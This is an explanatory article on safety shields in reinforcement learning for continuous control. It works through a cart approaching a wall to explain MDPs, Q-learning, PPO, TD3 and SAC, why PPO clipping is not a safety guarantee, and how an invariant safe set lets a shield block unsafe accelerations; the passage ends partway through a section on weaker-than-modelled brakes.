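# Reinforcement learning with safety shields in continuous control

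## What a shield does and why a learner needs one

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the learner, improves by trial and error. The learner acts, observes the result, receives a numerical score and adjusts its behaviour to score higher. Engineers use this method to train controllers for robots, cars, aircraft and power systems, where some errors break equipment or injure people. A shield is a separate component between the learner and the machine. It checks each action before it takes effect and blocks or changes those that could lead to failure.

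A learner needs a shield because it discovers what an action does by taking it, so an ordinary learner takes bad actions many times before it stops. Training does not guarantee safety afterwards either. Koenighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2024) point out in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that even a learner acting on its best current knowledge can make an unsafe choice. They trained a simulated delivery drone on a grid that it shared with a second drone, which they modelled as trying to collide with it. Without a shield, the learner eventually avoided collisions, but it accumulated violations during training. With a shield, it never collided and converged in a fraction of the time. Much of that speed-up was due to the task, since dodging the second drone was the hard part and the shield handled it.

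*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) advises against a shield where a simple controller meets the requirements or where engineers can verify the main controller exhaustively, because a shield adds costs and new ways to fail. Both conditions are rare when the main controller is a neural network trained by reinforcement learning.

### States, actions and rewards

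A small example makes the vocabulary concrete. A cart moves along a straight track towards a wall at 10 metres. Its position is p metres and its speed v metres per second, never less than 0. Every 0.5 seconds the learner chooses an acceleration a between −2 m/s² (full braking) and 2 m/s². Half a second later the cart has a new position p′ and a new speed v′:

p′ = p + 0.5v + 0.125a

v′ = v + 0.5a

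The cart has to stop before the wall. Take it at p = 6 and v = 3, with four metres of track left.

The pair (p, v) is the cart's state, the set of quantities that suffices to predict what an action will do. Position alone would not suffice, since a cart at 6 metres may be crawling or racing. The acceleration is the action. After each action the learner receives a reward, a single number. For the cart it might be the distance covered in that half second, which makes speed attractive and gives the wall no weight at all. The learner aims at the discounted return, which adds up all the rewards to come:

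R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later rewards. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away (50 seconds for the cart) counts about 37 per cent as much as an immediate one.

A policy is the rule the learner uses to pick an action in each state. The policy or the surroundings may be random, so the learner maximises the expected return, which is the average over many possible runs. The standard mathematical model of this problem is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of the states, actions, rewards and discount factor, together with a transition function that gives the probability of each next state. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

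If an MDP has few states and few actions, a learner can keep a table with one entry for each state-action pair. A table cannot list every position of the cart, because there are infinitely many between 6 and 7 metres. In continuous control, both states and actions vary over ranges like this. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) therefore defines the transition function as a probability density. Learners such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) use neural networks instead of a table. A shield can no longer label every action individually as safe or unsafe, so it must either describe a whole range of accelerations at once or test only the one that the policy has produced.

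### One time step of the shielded loop

With a shield in place, a single time step of the cart runs as follows.

1. The sensors report the state, p = 6 and v = 3.
2. The policy outputs a proposed action, say a = 2, full acceleration.
3. The shield checks the proposal against its safety model, a description of how the system moves and which disturbances can act on it. The cart's two equations give p′ = 7.75 and v′ = 4. That position is still short of the wall, but this is not enough: the shield must also establish that the cart could stop in time from there.
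4. If the check succeeds, the proposal passes unaltered. If it fails, the shield puts a safe action in its place.
5. The executed action, which may or may not equal the proposed one, reaches the motor, and the cart moves.
6. The learner receives the new state and the reward, and updates the policy.

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, call this arrangement post-posed shielding, because the shield acts after the learner chooses. In their alternative, preemptive shielding, the shield gives the learner only safe actions to choose from. Later work on continuous actions distinguishes replacement, projection and masking as ways to turn an unsafe proposal into a safe action. A post-posed shield has to stay in place after training because the finished policy may still propose unsafe actions, since the learner never experienced their consequences.

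Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023) describe the benefits of an ideal shield in *The Safety Filter*. The policy would in effect control a new system, made up of the machine and its shield, that cannot fail whatever action the policy proposes. Engineers could then design the shield without knowing the task, and train any learner on the combined system without building safety into the training. If the shield overrides only actions after which safety is no longer certain, the learner could also perform as well as any safe controller.

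For most robots of practical interest, nobody can compute a shield that blocks exactly the unsafe actions. Real shields err on the side of caution and block some safe actions too. A shield is called permissive if it rarely blocks safe actions and conservative if it often does.

### Two origins of the same idea

The term "shield" comes from computer science, where Roderick Bloem and others proposed in 2015 attaching a shield to a reactive system, a program that responds continually to inputs, to enforce safety properties while it runs. Alshiekh and colleagues applied the idea to reinforcement learning. In their method, the designer writes the safety requirement in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time such as "the tank never overflows", and supplies a coarse model of the environment with finitely many states. An algorithm then treats the problem as a game in which the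 environment can make any move the model allows. It finds the states from which the system can avoid failure forever, and the shield permits only actions certain to lead to another such state.

Their worked example is a water tank that holds 100 litres. Between 0 and 1 litre flows out each second, and between 1 and 2 litres flow in while a valve is open. To limit wear, the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. The resulting shield forbids opening the valve above 93 litres because three seconds of inflow could add six litres while possibly nothing flows out. The 93-litre threshold isn't written into the requirement but follows from planning ahead, which an alarm that sounds at the limit doesn't do.

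Even this small tank produced a game with 602 states. Krasowski and colleagues say the computation needed to build such a shield grows exponentially with the number of states, and conclude that the method suits only small discrete problems. Koenighofer and colleagues are more hopeful, reporting that current techniques can handle billions of states. For a cart or a robot arm, though, someone must first divide the continuous space into finitely many cells, and a finer division produces more cells.

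Control engineers had meanwhile developed the same loop for physical machines. In one example, a human pilot takes the learner's place. In May 2016 a student pilot in an F-16 lost consciousness in a turn of nearly 9 g, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. According to Hobbs and colleagues, an automatic ground-collision system then took over, rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The system simulates a recovery manoeuvre ahead of time and intervenes when the projected path meets the terrain. Its designers ranked doing no harm first, not interfering second and preventing collisions third. One pilot told researchers that a single false intervention would probably lead pilots to switch the system off, so a shield's permissiveness can determine whether it is used at all.

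Engineers usually call a shield a "safety filter". Hsu and colleagues describe it as a monitor that judges the proposed action and an intervention that modifies it, both of which rely on a fallback strategy that could keep the system safe. Hobbs and colleagues, who prefer the term "run time assurance", note that people in many fields have invented the idea independently, and they list "sandboxing" and "emergency braking" among its other names.

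The two vocabularies now overlap. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) classes model predictive shielding as a safety filter, while *Follow the STARs* (2025) defines shielding broadly, as a mechanism that monitors a controller at run time and overrides its actions if necessary. In this broad sense, any component that performs steps 3 and 4 of the loop is a shield. Some papers, such as *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), still use "shield" only for constructions over a finite abstraction. The difference is in the mathematics behind the check.

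### Three levels of assurance

Methods for safe reinforcement learning differ most in what they promise. Krasowski and colleagues sort them into soft constraints, probabilistic guarantees and hard guarantees.

The simplest soft constraint is a penalty: the designer subtracts something from the reward whenever the learner does something dangerous. The size of the penalty is hard to choose, and a large enough reward elsewhere can outweigh it. Constrained reinforcement learning separates the two quantities. In the formulation that Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, treat as standard, the learner seeks the policy π that solves

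maximise J(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d

where J is the expected return, J_c the expected discounted sum of a separate cost, and d a limit that the designer sets.

The constraint limits the expected cost, so it can allow some crashes. Suppose a crash costs 1 and ends the run, and everything else costs 0. Without discounting, J_c is then the probability of a crash, and a policy that crashes once in a hundred runs satisfies a limit of d = 0.01. Discounting loosens the limit further: with γ = 0.99, a crash at step 100 adds only 0.37 to the sum. Setting d to 0 would rule out crashes in theory, but the learner still has to find a policy that meets the limit. A common method subtracts λ times the cost from the reward and raises λ whenever the measured cost exceeds d, so the penalty for crashing rises only after the cost has been too high. Soft constraints need no model of the system, which may be reason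 enough to use them where failures do little harm. Kushwaha and colleagues call a limit that must hold at every step a stricter requirement, one that engineers often enforce with a safety filter.

A probabilistic guarantee bounds the chance of failure under stated assumptions:

P(no failure at any step) ≥ 1 − δ

An event with a small fixed chance at each step will eventually happen given unlimited time, so designers often limit the risk over a finite number of steps. Koenighofer and colleagues did this for a simulated drone that had a 5 per cent chance of being blown off course by gusts of wind. Their shields allowed a collision risk of 0, 3 or 5 per cent over the next 20 steps. When no risk was allowed, the drone learned to fly all the way round a building, but at 3 or 5 per cent it took a shorter path between the buildings and earned more reward.

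A policy can exceed such a percentage over a whole run, because a shield of this type allows any action after which a sufficiently safe continuation exists, and the policy can take a new risk at every step. Koenighofer and colleagues acknowledge this. In *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) prove that no shield can both enforce a probabilistic bound and leave every safe policy unrestricted. Their counterexample amounts to a coin toss that sends the system into one of two states, each of which offers one harmless action and one fatal one. If the permitted risk is 50 per cent, a policy that takes the fatal action in only one of the states is acceptable. A shield that leaves both such policies unrestricted must allow both fatal actions, so it also allows a policy that takes both and fails with certainty. The proof concerns finite MDPs, but the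 same situation could occur in a continuous system.

Under a hard guarantee, no failure ever occurs for any disturbance within stated bounds. Heck and colleagues note that the conflict disappears at this level, where a classical shield keeps the system safe and never blocks a policy that already meets the requirement. However, the shield treats a one-in-a-million gust as if it were certain, so it may block most actions. Whether that is acceptable depends on the stakes. Hsu and colleagues accept rare failures in a robot vacuum cleaner but not in a self-driving car, where unlikely events can be the most serious and a statistical assessment can miss them.

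A hard guarantee covers the real machine only if the safety model allows for everything relevant that the machine can do. For the cart, the model includes the assumption that full braking delivers 2 m/s². If a wet track cuts this to 1.5 m/s², the real cart may hit the wall, even though the proof is still valid for the model.

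## Choosing the learner: from value tables to PPO

A shield works with almost any learner, but the choice of learner affects how much experience training takes and whether it succeeds. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common choice in robotics, is easiest to understand as a response to the trouble older methods have with continuous actions.

### Q-learning and the size of its table

Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins proposed in 1989, works with a table of state-action pairs. The entry Q(s, a) estimates the discounted return from taking action a in state s and choosing the best actions from then on. Each step brings a reward r and a next state s′, after which the learner corrects one entry:

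Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The maximum runs over all actions a′ in the next state, and the step size η sets how far the entry moves. The bracket is the difference between the old estimate and a newer one. The newer estimate is the reward just received plus the best value in the table for the next state. Using one estimate to correct another is called bootstrapping.

Suppose the cart is at p = 6 and v = 3, and its reward is the distance it covers. Full acceleration earns 1.75 and leads to p = 7.75 and v = 4. If the old entry is 3 and the best entry for the new state is 2, then with γ = 0.99 the new estimate is 1.75 + 0.99 × 2 = 3.73. With η = 0.1, the entry rises from 3 to 3.073.

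Watkins and Peter Dayan proved in 1992 that the table converges to the optimal values with probability 1. The proof requires finitely many states and actions, bounded rewards and a discount factor below 1. The learner must also try every action in every state infinitely often, and the step sizes for each entry must shrink slowly enough that their sum is infinite but fast enough that the sum of their squares is finite. The sequence 1, 1/2, 1/3, … meets both conditions. A constant step size of 0.1 fails the second, and the entries never stop fluctuating if outcomes are random.

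Trying everything infinitely often includes accelerating fully right in front of the wall. A shield lets the learner propose this action safely. The theorem applies to the cart and its shield as one system, provided that the shield's decision depends only on the current state and the proposed action.

The cart's table has 30,000 entries (100 position cells of 10 centimetres, 60 speed cells of 0.1 m/s and five accelerations), which any computer can handle easily. A drone moving in a vertical plane has six state dimensions (two coordinates, a tilt angle and their three rates of change) and two action dimensions (its two thrusts). With 10 bins per dimension, its table has 10⁸ entries, and with 20 it has 20⁸, or 2.56 × 10¹⁰.

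Training time is a bigger problem than memory. At two steps per second, the cart would need about 19 months to visit every entry in the coarse table once and 400 years for the fine one, and convergence needs many visits. A simulator runs faster, but a table doesn't generalise, so what the learner finds out at 6.05 metres doesn't change its estimates at 6.15 metres.

### Deep Q-networks and the remaining maximum

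A deep Q-network (DQN) replaces the table with a neural network, so that experience in one state also changes the estimates for similar states. The network takes the state as input and outputs one value per action. Training adjusts its parameters θ to reduce the squared error

[r + γ max Q⁻(s′, a′) − Q_θ(s, a)]²

Here Q⁻ is an older copy of the network that changes only occasionally, so the target does not shift with every update. The learner also stores past transitions in a replay buffer and trains on random samples from it, which avoids training on runs of similar consecutive steps. DQN is therefore off-policy, meaning it can learn from actions another policy chose.

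This handles continuous states, but DQN still has to find the action with the highest value. It can compare five outputs when there are five possible accelerations, but a continuous action has to be an input to the network, and finding the best one means searching a function that may have many peaks. Lee (2026), in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, notes that this search can be a hard optimisation problem. DQN would have to solve it at every control step and again for every training target. Dividing the actions into bins makes the number of combinations grow exponentially again, since a robot arm with seven joints and five torques per joint has 5⁷ = 78,125 combinations.

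TD3 and SAC, described later, avoid the search by training a second network to output an action whose value is close to the maximum. PPO avoids it by adjusting the policy directly, without needing the maximum.

### The policy gradient

PPO's policy is a probability distribution over actions. For the cart, a network with parameters θ takes the state and outputs the mean μ of a Gaussian (a bell curve) with spread σ. Lee draws a number z from this Gaussian, and the randomness provides exploration. Because z can fall outside the motor's limits, Lee squashes it to get the acceleration a = 2 tanh z, which is always between −2 and 2. The density π_θ(a | s) then needs a correction for the squashing.

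The aim is to change θ so that the expected return J(θ) rises. A run τ consists of states and actions s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁ and so on, and its probability density is a product:

p_θ(τ) = p(s₀) · π_θ(a₀ | s₀) · p(s₁ | s₀, a₀) · π_θ(a₁ | s₁) · …

J is the integral of p_θ(τ)R(τ) over all runs, where R(τ) is the return of the run. Because the gradient of p equals p times the gradient of log p, the gradient of J is again an average over runs:

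∇J = E[R(τ) ∇log p_θ(τ)]

The logarithm turns the product into a sum. The terms for the starting state and for the system's motion do not contain θ, so their gradients are zero. What remains is the policy gradient:

∇J = E[R(τ) Σₜ ∇log π_θ(aₜ | sₜ)]

The learner can estimate this average from recorded runs without any equations for the cart, but the shield needs those equations. For a plain Gaussian, the derivative of log π with respect to the mean is (a − μ)/σ². If μ = 1, σ = 0.5 and the learner drew a = 2, the derivative is 4, so a high return raises the mean towards 2.

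In this form the estimate is very noisy, because every action gets credit for the whole run, including rewards that came before it. The learner can reduce this noise by dropping the earlier rewards and subtracting a baseline, a typical return for that state. Neither change affects the average gradient, because neither term depends on the current action and ∇log π averages to zero over the policy's own actions, whose probabilities always add up to 1.

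### The critic and the advantage

The usual baseline is the state value V(s), the expected return from state s under the current policy. The difference A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), where Q now also refers to the current policy, is the advantage of an action. It measures how much better the action is than what the policy does on average in that state. With the advantage in place of the return, the gradient becomes

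∇J = E[Σₜ A(sₜ, aₜ) ∇log π_θ(aₜ | sₜ)]

Strictly, each term also carries a factor γᵗ, which most implementations leave out.

Nobody knows V exactly, so a second network, the critic, learns it from the observed returns. The critic gives a one-step estimate of the advantage:

δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

This is the bracket from Q-learning without the maximum. It has little noise but inherits every error of the critic. Using the full observed return in place of the critic's forecast has the opposite drawback. Generalised advantage estimation (GAE) blends the two:

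Âₜ = δₜ + γλδₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

At λ = 0 only the one-step estimate counts. At λ = 1 the sum reduces to the observed return minus V(sₜ). (This λ has nothing to do with the penalty weight in constrained reinforcement learning.)

Suppose the cart accelerates fully twice from p = 6 and v = 3, and the critic's values for the first two states are 3 and 2. The first step gives δ₀ = 1.75 + 0.99 × 2 − 3 = 0.73. The second step covers 2.25 metres and ends the run at the wall, so there is no future value to add and δ₁ = 2.25 − 2 = 0.25. With λ = 0.95, the advantage of the first action is 0.73 + 0.99 × 0.95 × 0.25, or about 0.97. This estimate is positive, so the first action is rated better than the policy's average choice in that state, even though the cart went on to hit the wall.

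The code must handle the end of a run carefully. Lee distinguishes a real ending, such as a crash, after which the value is zero, from a cut-off that only limits data collection, after which the critic's forecast still belongs in the sum. *An Approximate Ascent Approach To Prove Convergence of PPO* (Döring, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) identifies a subtler fault. GAE is a weighted average of estimates that look one step ahead, two steps ahead and so on, and cutting the sum short puts all the leftover weight on the longest estimate. Correcting the weights substantially improved learning in a simulated moon landing, where much depends on the final reward.

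### The probability ratio and the clip

A policy gradient is valid only for the policy that collected the data. After one update, the learner would have to throw the batch away. PPO makes several passes over each batch and corrects for the mismatch with the probability ratio

ρₜ = π_θ(aₜ | sₜ) / π_old(aₜ | sₜ)

A ratio of 1.5 means the new policy gives the recorded action one and a half times its old density. When a shield has changed an action, the engineer must decide whether to record the original or the replacement, since the policy gives them different densities.

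Maximising the average of ρₜÂₜ starts out in the direction of the policy gradient. As the new policy moves away from the old one, however, it reaches states that the batch hardly covers, and the estimate becomes unreliable. PPO's predecessor, trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), limits the average KL divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ, and solves a constrained problem at every update. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, replaced the constraint with a simpler objective:

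L = E[min(ρₜÂₜ, clip(ρₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Âₜ)]

The clip function keeps the ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, or 0.8 and 1.2 when ε = 0.2.

| Ratio ρ | Advantage Â | Unclipped ρÂ | Clipped | Objective (the smaller) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | +2 | 3.0 | 1.2 × 2 = 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 0.5 | −2 | −1.0 | 0.8 × (−2) = −1.6 | −1.6 |
| 1.5 | −2 | −3.0 | 1.2 × (−2) = −2.4 | −3.0 |

In the first row, a good action has already become much more likely. The objective stays at 2.4 however far the ratio rises, so this sample no longer pushes the ratio up. In the second row, a bad action has become much less likely, and lowering the ratio further would not improve the objective either. In the third row, the update has made a bad action more likely. The minimum is then the unclipped value, whose gradient pushes the ratio back down.

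A small shift in the mean can change an action's density by more than the clip limit. For example, if σ = 0.5 and the mean moves from 1 to 1.05, the density at a = 2 rises by about 21 per cent.

One round of PPO therefore runs as follows.

1. The current policy collects a batch of steps, often from many simulated copies of the machine in parallel.
2. The critic's values go into δₜ and Âₜ for every step, which then stay fixed.
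3. The learner makes several passes over the batch in small portions, raising L and fitting the critic to the observed returns.
4. It discards the batch and starts again with the new policy.

Schulman and colleagues tested the clip on seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy got 0 and the best result 1. With ε = 0.2, PPO averaged 0.82. Without any clip or penalty, the average was −0.39, because on one task the learner ended up far worse than random.

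PPO's clip removes the incentive to move the probability ratio outside the range 1 ± ε, but it doesn't keep the ratio within that range. *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2019) reports ratios above 4 on almost all the tasks tested, with ε set to 0.2. Because all samples share one network, an update driven by other samples can push a clipped sample's ratio further out. The paper also proves that the KL divergence between the old and new policies can grow without bound while the ratio at the recorded action stays within the clipping range. For example, a Gaussian policy can become ever narrower and shift its mean so that the density at that action stays the same. Many implementations therefore also monitor the KL divergence and stop the passes over a batch early when it grows too large.

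### TD3 and SAC

PPO is on-policy, meaning it learns only from the actions of its current policy or a very recent one. The main alternatives for continuous control use a replay buffer, as DQN does.

| | PPO | TD3 | SAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | fresh batch, discarded after a few passes | replay buffer | replay buffer |
| Policy | stochastic | deterministic, with added noise for exploration | stochastic, with a bonus for randomness |
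| Critic | V(s) | two networks for Q(s, a) | two networks for Q(s, a) |
| Main weakness | needs many interactions | critic errors, sensitivity to the noise | critic errors |

TD3 (twin delayed deep deterministic policy gradient) replaces DQN's maximum over actions with a policy network, which it trains by gradient ascent on the critic's Q value to output the highest-valued action. This training also pushes the policy toward actions whose values the critic overestimates, so TD3 trains two critics and uses the lower of their two values in its targets. It also updates the policy less often than the critics and adds a little noise to the action used in the target.

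SAC (soft actor-critic) keeps the pair of critics but makes the policy random. Its target, as Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *FlashSAC*, give it, is

y = r + γ [min(Q₁(s′, a′), Q₂(s′, a′)) − α log π(a′ | s′)]

with a′ drawn from the current policy. The last term rewards the policy for staying unpredictable, and α sets how much that counts. SAC thus has a reason to keep exploring, where TD3 depends on noise that the engineer has to choose.

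Which of the three learns fastest depends on whether interactions with the environment or training time is more limited. Hamed, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints*, compared PPO and SAC on 18 simulated control tasks. SAC generally needed fewer interactions, but PPO, which ran 2,048 simulations in parallel, often produced a good policy in less wall-clock time. SAC ran in a single simulation, as is customary, so the result reflects how the algorithms are usually run as much as the algorithms themselves. When they varied masses, friction and other physical properties during training to make the policies robust, neither algorithm had a consistent advantage.

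Later variants run off-policy methods in the same parallel simulators. In *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) used fast versions of SAC and TD3 to train walking controllers for two humanoid robots in 15 minutes on one graphics card. PPO was clearly slower and did poorly when the simulation pushed the robot every one to three seconds. Kim and colleagues got a real humanoid to walk after about 20 minutes of training in simulation, compared with three hours for PPO. On their simpler tasks, with grippers and four-legged robots, the advantage over PPO was slight.

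Both teams were promoting their own methods, and they had to work to achieve the speed. Seo and colleagues report that a straightforward fast version of SAC was unstable until they tuned it, partly by averaging the two critics instead of taking the minimum, as standard SAC does. Kim and colleagues needed a network design that keeps weights and gradients within bounds. Ordinary SAC can still fail on an industrial problem. In a brief preliminary test for *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control* (2025), which concerns compressed-air systems, PPO converged quickly, but SAC did not converge reliably even after some tuning.

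SAC has a modest edge over TD3, the other off-policy method. In a benchmark from *Actor-Accelerated Policy Dual Averaging for Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Action Spaces* (2026), SAC had an aggregate score of 0.90 and TD3 had 0.80, although TD3 did very well on some tasks. TD3 suits an engineer who wants a policy that always gives the same action in the same state.

Existing data can also decide which learner to use. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) notes that off-policy learners can use recordings of human operators or conventional controllers. Many plants have years of such logs. In *FlashRFCL* (2026), where the learner had a single demonstration and a reward only for success, the fast versions of SAC and TD3 learned the tasks, but PPO failed completely. PPO could use the demonstration only as a source of starting states.

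PPO is simpler than SAC and probably sufficient for the cart, which has two state dimensions and takes little compute to simulate. The case for SAC is stronger when training on the real machine, which is one of the things a shield is meant to allow. Every interaction then takes time and wears the machine, so it is wasteful to discard each batch after a few passes, as PPO does.

### What happens to the convergence guarantee

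The convergence proof for Q-learning assumes that values are stored in a table, where correcting one entry leaves the others unchanged. Correcting a neural network's output in one state also changes its output in many others. Combined with bootstrapping and off-policy data, this can make the estimates diverge. In 1995 Leemon Baird constructed a small example in which the parameters grow without limit even with a linear approximation, which is far simpler than a neural network. SAC and TD3 combine neural networks, bootstrapping and off-policy data. Their twin critics and slowly changing target networks make divergence less common in practice but do not guarantee convergence. According to Kim and colleagues, the problem usually starts with the critic's errors about rarely visited actions, which enter its own targets and grow with repeated updates.

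PPO avoids the worst of this because its data are nearly on-policy, but a policy gradient method still has much weaker guarantees than the value table did. At best, it converges to a stationary point, where the gradient is zero and small changes to the policy no longer help, even though a far better policy may exist.

For PPO itself, proofs of even this weaker result are recent. Döring and colleagues treat it as gradient ascent with slightly wrong gradients. In the simplified case without sampling noise, and for a small enough step size η, they show that after C batches with K updates each, the smallest gradient met along the way satisfies

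min |∇J|² ≤ 2Δ₀/(ηCK) + c η²(K − 1)(2K − 1)

Here Δ₀ is the initial distance from the best achievable return, and c is a constant that depends on the problem. The first term shrinks as training continues. The second comes from reusing data, so it grows with the number of updates per batch and is zero when K = 1. The result assumes finitely many states and actions, so it does not apply to the cart.

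*A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping* (Su, Liu and colleagues, 2026) includes a critic that learns alongside the policy. The analysis has to assume that the critic can represent the true values and that the probability of every relevant action never falls below a fixed minimum. Its guarantees "do not cover unrestricted neural PPO", the version engineers use.

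None of this affects a shield whose proof rests only on the safety model. According to *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025), if the engineer treats the shield as part of the environment, the learning algorithm stays the same and keeps whatever guarantees it had, although PPO with neural networks has few.

### Why the clip does not make PPO safe

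In PPO, "proximal" and "trust region" refer to the distance between the old policy and the new one, not to physical safety. The ratio ρ compares the new density of an action with the old one and does not depend on the wall's position or the cart's braking distance. If both policies accelerate fully at p = 6 and v = 3, every ratio is exactly 1, so clipping has no effect and the cart still crashes.

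With distance as the reward, PPO will learn to crash. Two steps of full acceleration take the cart to the wall and earn 1.75 + 0.99 × 2.25, or about 3.98. Full braking stops the cart at 8.25 metres and earns about 2.24. Stopping just short of the wall earns slightly less than crashing, because the cart covers the same ground later, when rewards are discounted more. PPO's clipping only makes the policy approach this result in smaller steps.

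A penalty for crashing would change the preferred behaviour, but the Gaussian would still have tails. Suppose training has moved the mean at this state to −1, with σ = 0.5. The policy still proposes 0.5 m/s² or more about once in 740 visits. At 0.5, the cart arrives at p = 7.56 with v = 3.25 and needs at least 2.64 metres to stop, but has only 2.44. Many engineers therefore switch off the randomness after training and always use the mean. Lee cautions that this is a different policy from the one PPO trained, so it needs its own tests, and writes that "PPO clipping is not a safety filter". Squashing the action doesn't help either, because it only keeps the acceleration between −2 and 2 m/s², which still allows full acceleration half a metre from the wall.

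## Stating what must never happen

PPO's clipping does not take the wall into account, so the shield has to. To build the shield, the designer specifies four things: the states that must never occur, a model of how the system moves, bounds on how far the real system can depart from that model, and the interval at which the shield can act. The safety proof assumes all four.

### The failure set

The failure set contains every state that counts as an accident. *Safety with Agency* (2025), which develops a safety filter for racing drivers, defines it through a margin function g that is negative in exactly those states. Its failure set includes all states in which the car has left the track or is touching another car. For the cart,

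g(p, v) = 10 − p

so every state with p > 10 is a failure. A system with several requirements has several such functions, and it fails when any one of them drops below zero.

For a robot among obstacles, the margin is usually a signed distance, which is positive outside an obstacle and negative inside it. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (Derajić, 2026) subtracts a required clearance from this distance, so the margin reaches zero while the robot is still that far from the obstacle. The cart's 10-metre line can likewise be set a few centimetres in front of the wall.

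No shield can prevent every collision, since another driver can always run into a parked robot. Krasowski and colleagues note that designers often settle for "legal" or "passive" safety, which doesn't count unavoidable collisions caused by others as violations. Before any calculation starts, the designer has to decide which collisions the robot is responsible for.

### Why checking one step ahead fails

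The simplest shield computes the next state and blocks any action that leads into the failure set. At p = 6 and v = 3, it allows full acceleration because the cart's next position, 7.75 metres, is short of the wall. It doesn't check whether the cart could then stop in time by braking as hard as it can.

| Time (s) | Position (m) | Speed (m/s) | Next action (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 3 | +2 |
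| 0.5 | 7.75 | 4 | −2 |
| 1.0 | 9.5 | 3 | −2 |
| 1.5 | 10.75 (past the wall) | 2 | |

The crash was certain from 7.75 metres on, although neither that state nor the next one, at 9.5 metres, is in the failure set. Derajić calls such states inevitable collision states. Checking two steps ahead would not have helped, because both states pass the check.

*Designing Barrier Functions for Graceful Safety Control* (2026) similarly warns that when a controller commands acceleration, an object approaching a wall too fast may hit it even from a starting position that looks safe by distance alone. Designers may notice the problem only when their shield runs out of permitted actions, and may then try to retune it. In an example from *On the Degree of Safety* (2026), where an object moves between two walls, retuning a filter based on distance alone restored the permitted actions only temporarily. The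 paper recommends first checking whether the supposedly safe set contains states from which no recovery is possible, because retuning cannot make those states recoverable.

### The invariant safe set

The cart is safe as long as it can still stop. Braking at 2 m/s² from speed v takes v/2 seconds and covers v²/4 metres, so the condition is

p + v²/4 ≤ 10

The left side is the point where the cart would stop if it braked fully from now on. At p = 6 and v = 3, this point is at 8.25 metres. After half a second of full acceleration, it is at 7.75 + 4 = 11.75 metres, which is why the one-step check failed.

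Full braking keeps the cart inside this set. With a = −2, the next state gives

p′ + v′²/4 = (p + 0.5v − 0.25) + (v − 1)²/4 = p + v²/4

so the resting point stays where it is. Below 1 m/s the cart stops before the half second is over. The two equations of motion would then have it roll backwards, so the model needs an extra rule: the cart stops at p + v²/4 and stays there. The condition holds in this case too.

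The states that satisfy the condition form an invariant safe set, meaning that none of them is a failure and each has an available action that keeps the system in the set. For the cart, this is the largest such set, because outside it the cart hits the wall even under full braking. Control engineers call the largest such set the maximal safe set or the viability kernel.

Smaller invariant sets are also safe. The states in which the cart stands still in front of the wall form one, but a shield built on this set alone would never let the cart move. *Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2021) starts from these states and adds every state from which full braking reaches them without an accident, which gives the large set again. The cart's set takes a few lines of algebra, but systems with more dimensions need numerical methods, which the next section describes.

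### Safe actions and why they never run out

An action is safe if the next state is still in the set. At p = 6 and v = 3, an acceleration a leads to p′ = 7.5 + 0.125a and v′ = 3 + 0.5a, so the condition becomes

7.5 + 0.125a + (3 + 0.5a)²/4 ≤ 10

Multiplying out and collecting terms gives

a² + 14a − 4 ≤ 0

which holds between −14.28 and 0.28. The motor cannot go below −2, so the safe action set at this state runs from −2 to 0.28 m/s². The shield therefore rejects the proposed +2 but would accept gentle acceleration. At 0.28 the cart arrives at 7.535 metres with a speed of 3.14 m/s and needs 2.465 metres to stop, exactly the distance that remains. In that new state only full braking is safe.

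A shield that executes only safe actions will always find another one. The proof is by induction.

1. The cart starts in the set, since 8.25 ≤ 10.
2. Suppose it is in the set at step t. Full braking would keep it there, so the safe action set contains at least −2.
3. Whichever safe action the shield executes, the cart is in the set at step t + 1, by the definition of a safe action.

The cart is therefore in the set at every step. Because v²/4 is never negative, p never exceeds 10. The policy does not appear in the proof, so the result holds whether or not the policy has been trained.

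Krasowski and colleagues prove the general version the same way. They point out that if training runs have a fixed length, the last state of a run must be safe but needs no safe action. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* uses a similar induction for systems with uncertain transition probabilities, where the argument has to hold for every choice an adversary could make.

### What happens if the brakes are weaker than the model

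Suppose worn brake pads slow the cart at only 1.6 m/s², while the shield still assumes 2 m/s². The cart accelerates at the permitted 0.28 m/s² and reaches 7.535 metres at 3.14 m/s, as before. It then brakes fully, but it needs 3.14²/3.2 = 3.08 metres to stop and has only 2.465, so it hits the wall at about 1.4 m/s.

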